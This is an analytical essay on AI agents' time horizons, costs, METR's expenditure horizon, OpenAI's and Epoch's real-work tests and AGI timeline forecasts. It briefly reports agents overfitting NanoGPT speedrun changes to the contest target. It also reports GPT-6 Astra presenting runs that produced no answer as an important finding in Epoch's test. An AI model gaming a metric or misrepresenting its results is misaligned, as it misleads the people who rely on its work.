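Both columns are also calculated as if every task of a given length were equally hard for the agent. The Weibull curve gives a 35% chance of success at 8 hours. Suppose the agent has a 65% chance on half of these tasks and a 5% chance on the other half. The average is still 35%, but the easier tasks take about 1.5 attempts on average and the harder ones 20, so the average cost of a success is about $860 instead of $229.

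The client should therefore retry only if the chance of success is greater than the agent's cost divided by the engineer's, which is one in twelve here, or about 8.3%. In the mixed example, a task that has failed three times is probably one of the hard ones. A fourth attempt has just under an 8% chance of success, so she should give the task to the engineer.

### Are agents' hourly costs rising?

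These examples keep the agent's price per human hour fixed. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether that price was rising along with the horizons. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If horizons and costs per task both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs per task grow faster than horizons, the leading agents become less competitive with people even as their horizons lengthen.

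Ord asked METR for its cost data. METR replied that its total spending would be misleading, because it wants to find the best performance a model can reach regardless of cost. It runs each model until performance stops improving, and sometimes spends many times more than the model needed to reach that level.

Ord instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which plots each model's horizon against the money spent per task. For each model, he found the spending level with the lowest hourly cost and compared that cost with the hourly cost near the model's full horizon. The cost of human labor on the chart was $120 an hour.

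| Agent | Hourly cost at a shorter horizon | Hourly cost near its full horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40, its lowest | $13 |
| GPT-5 | about $13, at 45 minutes | $120, at 2 hours |
| o3 | $40, its lowest | $350, at 1.5 hours |

GPT-5 fails half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, the full length of its horizon. If each retry has an independent chance of success, successful work on these tasks costs $240 per human hour, twice the engineer's rate.

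Lengthening GPT-5's horizon from 45 minutes to 2 hours raises the cost of an attempt from about $10 to $240, so each doubling of the horizon multiplies the cost by roughly ten.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that practical use of agents will fall further and further behind METR's trend. However, he compared only a few models and did not plot their costs against release dates. Some of his figures are also evidence against a steady rise. Grok 4 came out about a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had the same lowest hourly cost, 40 cents. GPT-5 came out after o3, had a longer horizon and cost about a third as much per hour near its limit.

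The prices are uncertain too. METR had apparently estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's, and Ord suspects the true costs were several times lower. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others, though longer horizons are still associated with more computation.

METR does not appear to have replied to the finished analysis. Three months earlier, Rein had told AXRP that METR limited recent models to about 8 million tokens per task. He didn't have exact figures, but he thought this was at least ten times cheaper than paying an expert for the longer tasks. His estimate is hard to reconcile with Ord's costs for o3 and GPT-5, though overestimated prices could explain much of the difference. But Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive, and he wanted METR to measure the best success rate available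 at each cost.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which compares agents and people on the same budget. It is the amount of money at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent is better value than the person only below that amount.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes over 82 successive records. By then, AI agents had received credit for four recent records, according to an earlier METR post (2026).

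To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who estimated that six of their records took about 142 hours of work. Together, those records made training 9.8% faster, so each 1% took about 14 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. After correcting for the model's tendency to underestimate, METR settled on 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

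That figure may be much too low. One contributor spent about 500 more hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours the six records took on average. Including this time would raise the human cost and make the agents look better by comparison.

METR then ran six AI models, starting from the record of March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run for the model and its experiments. When it retested the results, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster.

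At METR's rate, a person would have needed about $3,750 to match the full gain from Opus 4.8. Agents' progress slowed as they spent more, while the cost of human progress stayed fairly steady. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement soon picks the ones within its reach, so running it again won't double the gain.

Some of the gains were also of little use. The contest's maintainer would accept only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected changes that were too closely fitted to the contest's target, such as stopping training as soon as the model reached it. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he praised GPT-5.5 for a faster way of loading data.

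### What the measure adds to a time horizon

A time horizon scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, whereas an expenditure horizon uses the size of the improvement, so each run provides more information. An expenditure horizon also includes the cost of experiments, which a time horizon leaves out. Experiments made up about 70–90% of the spending in most of METR's runs, and their cost may limit how much agents can speed up AI research.

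The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and the ranking of the two models reverses in the first row. When human work is cheap, the person overtakes the agent before the agent finds its first substantial gain. METR argues that the size of the improvement at the crossing point is more stable than the dollar amount. This is true of the last two rows, where Opus 4.8 gains about 1.3% and 1.4%, but in the first row it gains only 0.12%.

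An expenditure horizon is also larger than the amount an agent saves. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% speed-up for $500 and then finds nothing more. The same gain costs $2,500 with a person, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500. The client should stop paying for the agent after $500, which saves her $2,000 compared with hiring the person.

METR tested only agents working alone, although most researchers work alongside them. A researcher who knows which ideas to pursue might get much more from the same agent. The measure also works best on problems where progress is fairly smooth and easy to verify. In research that depends on occasional breakthroughs, there may be no steady rate of human progress to compare the agent's with.

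Training data can distort the results too. In earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 used improvements from later records that were in its training data. METR therefore switched to the March 2026 record and found no sign that the models were using later improvements. It couldn't rule out that developers had trained their models on the contest itself, in which case the agents' early results would look strong but their progress would stall sooner.

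The estimates are already out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. If agents eventually outperform people at every budget, the two curves will never cross, so there will be no expenditure horizon. METR would then have to measure agents as it measures people, by the cost of each further 1%.

### Success at a fixed budget

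The speedrun results are good evidence that newer models achieve more for the same money. GPT-5 found no real improvement with up to $10,000, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements. METR gave them the same tools, so the difference probably came from the models. But the results cover only one problem, with apparently one run per model.

Ord's figures suggest a similar improvement in time horizons. o3 cost about $525 per attempt to reach its full 1.5-hour horizon, while GPT-5 reached 2 hours for about $240. Better models therefore account for at least some of the growth on METR's chart, unless the price estimates were wrong by very different factors for the two models.

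OpenAI reports that the median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month. For a researcher at the 90th percentile it reached $23,000, about twice the September figure. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, $2,400 would pay for 16 hours of human work. Agents' success rates on OpenAI's research tasks rose over the same year, but the published totals don't show whether researchers gave agents more tasks or spent more on each one.

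The difference affects how long growth can last. Suppose the horizon at a fixed budget doubles every seven months, while the horizon with no spending limit doubles every four. If each doubling beyond the fixed-budget horizon multiplies the cost by ten, as it did for GPT-5, the cost of an attempt at the full horizon rises about 19-fold a year, while the cost of paying people to do those tasks rises only eightfold. An agent that starts at a tenth of the cost of a person would cost the same in less than three years, after which the faster trend would no longer be worth paying for.

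METR could test this by running several generations of models on the same tasks with budgets of, say, $10, $100 and $1,000 per attempt, and publishing a time horizon for each budget.

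## Checking horizons against real work

A longer horizon brings practical returns only if agents also complete longer tasks in real jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the results. As Lee points out, workplace tasks often connect to other tasks and involve other people, and their goals can change. Colleagues may also disagree about whether the work is good.

Tests could greatly overstate the length of the tasks agents can complete in real work and still show the right growth rate. Suppose agents in a company can complete tasks only a tenth as long as those they complete for METR. If that fraction stays the same, real horizons double as often as test horizons but lag by 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. If the fraction shrinks over time, the tests overstate the growth as well as the length.

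### Witkin's criticism of the tasks and testers

Witkin bases much of his case against METR's chart on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. The tasks are scored automatically, which rules out much open-ended work. They don't involve other agents and rarely require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. The environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

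The lack of punishment for mistakes could matter a lot on its own, because an agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes can complete tasks ten times as long as it could if every mistake were final.

METR rated its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", and no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the tasks in the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. But those models date from March 2025 or earlier, when the longest horizon was about an hour, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. It also doesn't show how fast agents were improving on messy tasks.

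Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Of the 35 families of HCAST tasks he could check, 11 have public solutions and another 10 have public tasks but no public solutions. If newer models had memorised more of these solutions than older ones, METR's chart would overstate growth.

He objects that METR based its human times on only about three successful attempts per task, by engineers it recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. Random differences between three people partly average out over a hundred or more tasks, but a bias that all the testers share does not.

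He adds that METR paid its testers by the hour, which rewards slow work. METR also paid a bonus for success, equal to half the hourly rate times the average time on the task, and a bonus twice as large for being the fastest. On a task that averages four hours, an engineer paid $80 an hour would earn $560 by finishing in five hours. If she finished in three, she would earn $720 if she was the fastest and $400 if she wasn't. An engineer with no hope of being fastest therefore earns more from that task by working slowly, although she earns less per hour. Witkin has a point, but the incentive to work slowly is weaker than it would be with hourly pay alone. Slow testers would distort the growth rate only if they were slower by a different ratio on long tasks than on short ones.

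Witkin's criticisms are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the length of a real assignment. Records of actual work can help determine whether the growth rate is wrong too.

### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
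| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In the OpenAI report covered by TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, a task counts as a success only if nobody had to intervene. OpenAI's earlier report, from September, used a looser standard. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, notes that people had intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report, and that its charts left out uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 50%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The figures from the two reports are therefore not comparable.

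The November results differ greatly between kinds of work. OpenAI published some of the following rates in its introduction, and the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the others:

| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
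| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 54 percentage points, more than twice the improvement between March and October on either length of task. This may be partly because monitoring takes a long time but few steps. Someone who watches a training run for four hours may spend most of that time waiting, whereas four hours of programming can involve hundreds of decisions.

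### Turning the success rates into horizons

METR's log-logistic curve gives a rough time horizon for each month. If the tasks in each group are at the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the curve through the two March points has a slope (β) of 1.0, and the October curve has a slope of 0.66.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 0.8 hours | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
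| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

This is a rough calculation from four rounded percentages, not a measurement OpenAI published. On this calculation, the 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew.

The 80% result is very fragile. All the tasks took at least two hours, so the 16-minute horizon depends entirely on extending the curve to shorter tasks. Better results on long tasks can even shorten the horizon. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper, and the estimated 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes.

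Using the same slope in both months changes the conclusion. With β at 0.83, the 50% horizon rises from 0.6 to 2.5 hours and the 80% horizon from 7 to 28 minutes, so both double about every 3.5 months. These curves come within 1.5 points of each of OpenAI's four percentages, a gap that is probably smaller than the error in the percentages themselves. OpenAI's two groups of tasks therefore support rapid growth in the 50% horizon but don't show whether reliability on shorter tasks has stalled.

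### A changing mix of tasks

Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices may change as agents improve. OpenAI acknowledges that such changes may explain part of the increase (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación*, 2026).

Suppose researchers assign only two kinds of task, monitoring, at which agents succeed 79% of the time, and writing code for running models, at which they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the assignments, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents hadn't improved. If monitoring instead fell from 40% to 10%, the overall rate would stay about the same even if agents improved by 16 percentage points at both kinds of task.

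As researchers come to trust agents, they may also give them harder tasks of the same length. Reporting success separately for each kind of work would not correct for this. OpenAI could get a much better estimate by keeping a sample of the March tasks, with the files as they were at the time, and running the October agents on them.

Agents' success rates barely cover some kinds of work. OpenAI classified its agents' activity between January and August by phase of research, and high-level planning remained rare, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). If researchers do the planning themselves because agents do it badly, the success rates cover only the easier part of the job.

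### Naam's 33-fold gap

Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that METR's chart overstates what agents can do at work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which published similar data when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The corresponding benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

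Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. Without the adjustment, the gap would be wider.

Even a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 10% of assignments are impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, but only 56% to reach 50%. With the October slope, these impossible tasks shorten the 80% horizon by about 65% and the 50% horizon by about 29%. If more than 20% are impossible, the agent can't reach 80% at any task length, so it has no 80% horizon. METR removes faulty tasks where it can, so part of the gap at 80% probably reflects the quality of instructions at work rather than the agents' ability. Employers who give unclear instructions still have to deal with the resulting failures.

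The benchmark side of the comparison is uncertain too. Naam estimated the newest models' horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's index is based, rather than using METR's direct measurements. He counted every five points as a doubling of the horizon, so an error of five points would double or halve the gap. The gap at OpenAI would be 15-fold if measured against the 80% horizon of about four hours that he reads from METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview, though OpenAI's agents in October were probably stronger than that model.

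### Skilled insiders and constant gaps

One reply to Naam is that researchers at OpenAI know their own code and do these tasks faster than METR's testers would. A task that takes an insider 16 minutes might take an outside contractor two or three hours. Naam accepts that experts might be up to ten times faster, but his gaps are larger than that. A tenfold correction would leave 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold gaps, or about two doublings, which would take seven or eight months at the recent pace.

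The reply is stronger at a 50% success rate. Faisal's report suggests that OpenAI's newest agents can complete week-long tasks half the time on METR's scale. If so, their horizon is about 40 hours, 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's own data. METR found that maintainers of its code were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors. At the top of that range, insiders' speed alone could explain the gap. That would be a good defence of METR's measurements, but it wouldn't make the agents more useful to OpenAI, which needs to know how they compare with its own staff.

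A constant gap would leave the growth rate unchanged, as a constant error in the human times does. But Naam argues that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's two groups of tasks give mixed support to that answer. At METR's pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would double 1.9 times from March to October. With a separate slope for each month, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks doubled 1.4 times, so its gap from METR's trend grew by about half. The 80% horizon doubled only 0.4 times, so its gap tripled. With the same slope in both months, the gap barely changed at either level.

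Naam used more of OpenAI's monthly data, so his finding deserves more weight than these estimates. But his comparison covers only four months, in which METR's trend predicts about one doubling. A shift towards harder assignments, or a modest change in the shape of the success curve, could hide a doubling of the horizon at 80% success. The evidence that real horizons are much shorter than test horizons is currently much better than the evidence that real horizons are growing more slowly.

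Horizons also don't measure what agents contribute to work they share with people. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers in a poll preferred the company's newest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help combined with a 2024 model. The group was small and its members build the product, but their opinions fit an agent that often saves time even when it needs help. Infobae also reports that Anthropic staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions.

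### Tasks that require judgement

Choosing a research direction is harder to train for than programming, because no program can quickly check whether the choice was good. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included two tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

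Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises AI benchmarks, welcomed these more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but said much more work is needed. Finding no useful designs is also hard to interpret without knowing how many the models produced. If none of 20 designs was useful, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 14% with 95% confidence. Experienced researchers also propose many evaluations that their colleagues reject, so it matters how the models compare with people.

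We can't tell from these results whether judgement is improving more slowly than programming. An agent that never succeeds has no measurable horizon, and its ability could improve for years before its first success. To find out, METR would need to repeat the tasks with several generations of models and give partial credit, so that a nearly useful design scores higher than a bad one.

OpenAI's researchers also see judgement as a human strength. Those who worked on post-training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. But some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas for the newer model in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These accounts are a small sign of improvement, but they rely on people's memories of conversations in which both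 sides contributed.

### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) judged the results by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

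Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised each piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

Some of the errors were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. An automatic test might have confirmed that the code ran and the report had the right format, but missed that the conclusion was wrong. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one.

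The models did better at well-defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at open-ended work. Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that job. Removing tasks as models master them keeps a test difficult but hides progress, so anyone comparing future scores should put the removed tasks back in.

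A score of 65% might be closer to full automation than it looks, for the same reason that small accuracy gains can lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. Suppose a job has ten independent requirements and the agent meets each one 65% of the time. It meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. If it met each requirement 93% of the time, it would meet all ten about half the time. Steady progress on individual requirements could produce a sudden rise in the number of jobs an employer can hand over to agents.

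That calculation treats all the requirements as equally difficult. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met the easier ones, citing models that suggest promising research directions but fail to turn them into practical experiments. If the remaining requirements are much harder, progress could stall before any whole job is acceptable.

Newer models still don't meet Epoch's standard for employees. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others, and all six failed. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, but they weren't good enough to do these jobs alone. Models could have improved substantially without passing, since one that rose from 65% to 90% would still fail.

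### Horizons in other fields

In METR's 2025 comparison of fields, the trends were similar but the horizons were very different. The similar trends make it less likely that exponential growth is limited to METR's own tasks. But because the horizons differ so much, the comparison doesn't justify applying a horizon measured on software tasks to another job.

The human times also differ between studies. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons on the WeirdML problems and finds that a single curve fits models from June 2023 to February 2026 well. Its human times are a language model's estimates for a typical AI researcher working without AI. For the RE-Bench tasks, METR timed real people and let them use language models. People with AI help finish sooner, so the tasks count as shorter and an equally capable agent gets a lower horizon. A difference between two published horizons may therefore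 come from how researchers obtained the human times rather than from differences between fields.

If agents' horizons in another field were 50 times shorter than in software but doubled at the same pace, that field would be 5.6 doublings behind. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach today's software horizon in about 20 months. At one every seven months, it would take more than three years. If its horizons doubled more slowly than software's, the field would fall further behind every year.

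Many jobs combine work from several fields, so an agent's weakest field can limit the whole job. Suppose a report requires a two-hour analysis and a chart that takes a designer an hour. With constant hazard rates, an agent with a 50% horizon of 20 hours for analysis and one hour for design completes the report 47% of the time. Doubling its analysis horizon raises that to only 48%, while doubling its design horizon raises it to 66%.

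## Projecting task length forward

To project task length, a forecaster needs a starting horizon, a doubling time and an assumption about how the doubling time will change. The examples here start from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra. The number of doublings needed to reach a longer horizon is:

*n* = log₂(target / 40 hours)

A working month of about 167 hours is 2.06 doublings away, and a working year of about 2,000 hours is 5.64.

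### Constant, shrinking and slowing growth

If every doubling takes the same number of months, *D*, the horizon reaches the target after:

*t* = *n* × *D*

Suppose instead that each doubling takes a fixed fraction, *f*, less time than the one before. The doublings then take *D*, *D*(1 − *f*), *D*(1 − *f*)² and so on, which add up to:

*t* = *D* × (1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*) / *f*

Growth could also slow. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as limits that could soon hold back the inputs to AI progress. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of R&D compute. If both rates halve every *H* months, the time to the target is:

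*t* = −*H* × log₂(1 − *n* × *D* × ln 2 / *H*)

With *f* at 10% and *H* at 24 months, the formulas give:

| Growth from 40 hours in September 2026 | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 14.4 months (November 2027) | 39.5 months (December 2029) |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 7.4 months (April 2027) | 20.3 months (May 2028) |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less | 7.0 months (April 2027) | 16.1 months (January 2028) |
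| Growth starts at the 3.6-month pace and halves every two years | 8.4 months (May 2027) | 30.6 months (March 2029) |

The projected dates in the last three rows differ by less than six weeks for tasks that take a working month, but by more than a year for tasks that take a working year. Watching horizons grow from a week to a month will therefore provide little evidence about which kind of growth is under way, especially since a twofold error in the starting horizon shifts the dates by one doubling time.

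In the slowing case, growth fades out, so the horizon has a ceiling. If the doubling time starts at 3.6 months, the ceiling is about 31,000 hours, or 16 working years. If it starts at seven months, the ceiling is about seven working months. With a milder slowdown, in which the horizon doubles every 3.6 months until the start of 2028 and half as fast afterwards, it reaches a working year only about four months later than it would without the slowdown.

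In the shrinking case, the horizon has no ceiling and passes every length by a fixed date, because all the doublings together, however many there are, take no more than *D*/*f*, which is 36 months here. The horizon would pass 80,000 hours, about a 40-year career, in September 2028 and become infinite a year later.

The date when the horizon becomes infinite depends almost entirely on *f*. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, that date falls in 2032, and if each takes 15% less, it falls in 2028. In both cases, the horizon reaches a working month at nearly the same time, with the dates no more than two weeks apart. Nobody could measure *f* this precisely from the existing data, so a forecast that assumes shrinking doubling times needs support from other evidence.

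### Whether horizons can become unlimited

The AI Futures Project argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the trend should "eventually shoot to infinity". One way this could happen is if an agent catches and fixes all of its mistakes. No mistake would then end the task, and the length formula would put no limit on how long a task the agent could complete.

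But an agent can keep getting better at repairing its mistakes without ever repairing all of them. Halving the share it fails to repair only doubles task length, so task length could become infinite by a fixed date only if that share reached zero by then. Some mistakes, such as misunderstanding what the client wanted, leave no evidence for the agent to find.

An agent can outperform people at every task length and still have a finite horizon. If people complete only 20% of ten-year projects and an agent completes 30%, the agent is better at them than people are, but its 50% horizon is shorter than ten years. The AI Futures Project concedes that the matter is confusing and depends on how one interprets horizon lengths.

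A very distant limit may make no practical difference, though. If an agent made one unrepaired mistake in ten million steps, and each step would take a human two minutes, its 50% horizon would be more than a hundred working years.

The next argument is that very long tasks may need few skills that shorter ones don't. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes it in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He thinks people use the same skills on tasks of a few months as on tasks of a few years, but that a task of several months requires more than the skills for a day's or a week's work. If he's right, an agent that had learned to manage a three-month project could progress to a three-year one without learning much more.

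Greenblatt did not expect this to shorten doubling times much before agents reached an 80% horizon of one month. He thought AI would acquire such general skills at longer task lengths than people do, and he noted that a plain exponential still fitted the data well. The argument also holds only if the hardest step in a long project is no harder than the hardest steps in shorter ones, which is less likely in research than in, say, building large but conventional software.

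The last argument is that AI will speed up its own development. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the key question is whether this feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate progress even if compute stays fixed.

The time it takes task length to double keeps shrinking only if research keeps getting faster. If AI assistance makes research 1.7 times as fast and the speed-up then stays at that level, the doubling time falls once and then stays constant. For each doubling to take 10% less time than the last, the pace of research must rise by 11% with every doubling, which compounds to another 1.7-fold increase after five doublings.

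Limited compute for experiments works against acceleration, and good ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. In the AI Futures Project's model, the outcome depends on whether AI's research taste, its skill at choosing directions and interpreting experiments, improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The simulated outcomes range from superintelligence within months of AI taking over all AI research to an acceleration that fades until developers add compute.

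This argument has the most evidence of the three, because METR found signs of AI speeding up research at Anthropic. It is also the least certain to keep holding, because it depends on how two rates change under conditions nobody has observed.

### How the AI Futures Project uses horizons

The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its December 2025 model forecasts the arrival date of an Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a company's coding. The forecasters extend METR's chart and guess what horizon an Automated Coder would need. The model uses both to set the effective compute required, then simulates how compute, human labour and AI assistance will grow. Because many inputs are guesses, the forecasters run the model many times with different values.

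The model's dates were three to five years later than those from the group's previous model, mostly because the forecasters assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. They say these modelling changes moved their views more than new evidence did.

By April 2026, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts back toward earlier dates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

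Those forecasts include substantial acceleration. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026, which is 10.7 doublings short of a working year. If every doubling took four months, an agent would reach a one-year horizon in about September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. Reducing the requirement from three years to one removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at this pace.

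A commenter on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), the LessWrong version of the post, noticed a similar gap in Greenblatt's forecasts. The newer trend brought month-long tasks at 80% reliability only about six months closer, but Greenblatt had moved his date for full automation of AI research by two years. He replied that he now expected faster progress, more acceleration from AI, and doubling times to start shrinking sooner. Much of the shift therefore came from his assumptions about how the trend would change.

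In August 2026, the AI Futures Project stopped relying on horizons alone. It explained that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that disagreements about how the trend bends lead to vastly different predictions. It now also sets the requirement using AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers).

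The uplift method assumes that the extra speed AI gives engineers, which is uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling engineers' speed, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The method therefore predicts an Automated Coder around May 2028.

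All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo considers a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is less reassuring because the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. But replacing the one-year horizon with a 20-fold speed-up fixes a real weakness, because an employer can more easily say what the speed-up would mean.

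Horizons matter even less in the group's latest forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from METR's study of Anthropic that AI has made progress at the company 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. The forecasters now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's entire human research staff, in 2027. Their simpler methods extrapolate research taste, employees' reports of their own productivity, or the share of research tasks that AI does, and mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

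This is a large change to base mainly on one heavily redacted METR study of one company. If extra compute explains much of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, the 1.7 would also be lower. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are treating a real possibility as the most likely outcome.

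### How earlier projections turned out

Against the 40 hours reported for September 2026, most earlier forecasts were too low:

| Forecast | Made | Horizon predicted or implied | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues' seven-month trend | March 2025 | 6 hours | September 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Months | Late 2026 |
| Greenblatt | August 2025 | 11 hours | September 2026 |
| METR staff | Late 2025 | Somewhat over 20 hours | End of 2026 |
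| Cotra | Early 2026 | 24 hours | End of 2026 |

Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years agents would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. If the 50% horizon doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025, it would reach one working month in about June 2029. Starting from 40 hours now, horizons would have to slow to one doubling every 16 months to reach a working month that late. Kwa and colleagues also suggested that horizons might have begun doubling every four months in 2024, which would have implied a horizon of about 23 hours by September 2026.

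Greenblatt's forecasts were first too high and then too low. He had thought that agents might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. He therefore forecast that the horizon would double about every 170 days, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, about seven months ahead of that pace.

He also gave a 25% chance that agents would have an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028. Naam reads METR's chart as showing that Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours in April 2026. If that is right and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, agents' 80% horizon would reach one working month in November 2027. A one-month horizon by the start of 2028 now looks more likely than Greenblatt thought, but only if the recent pace continues for more than another year.

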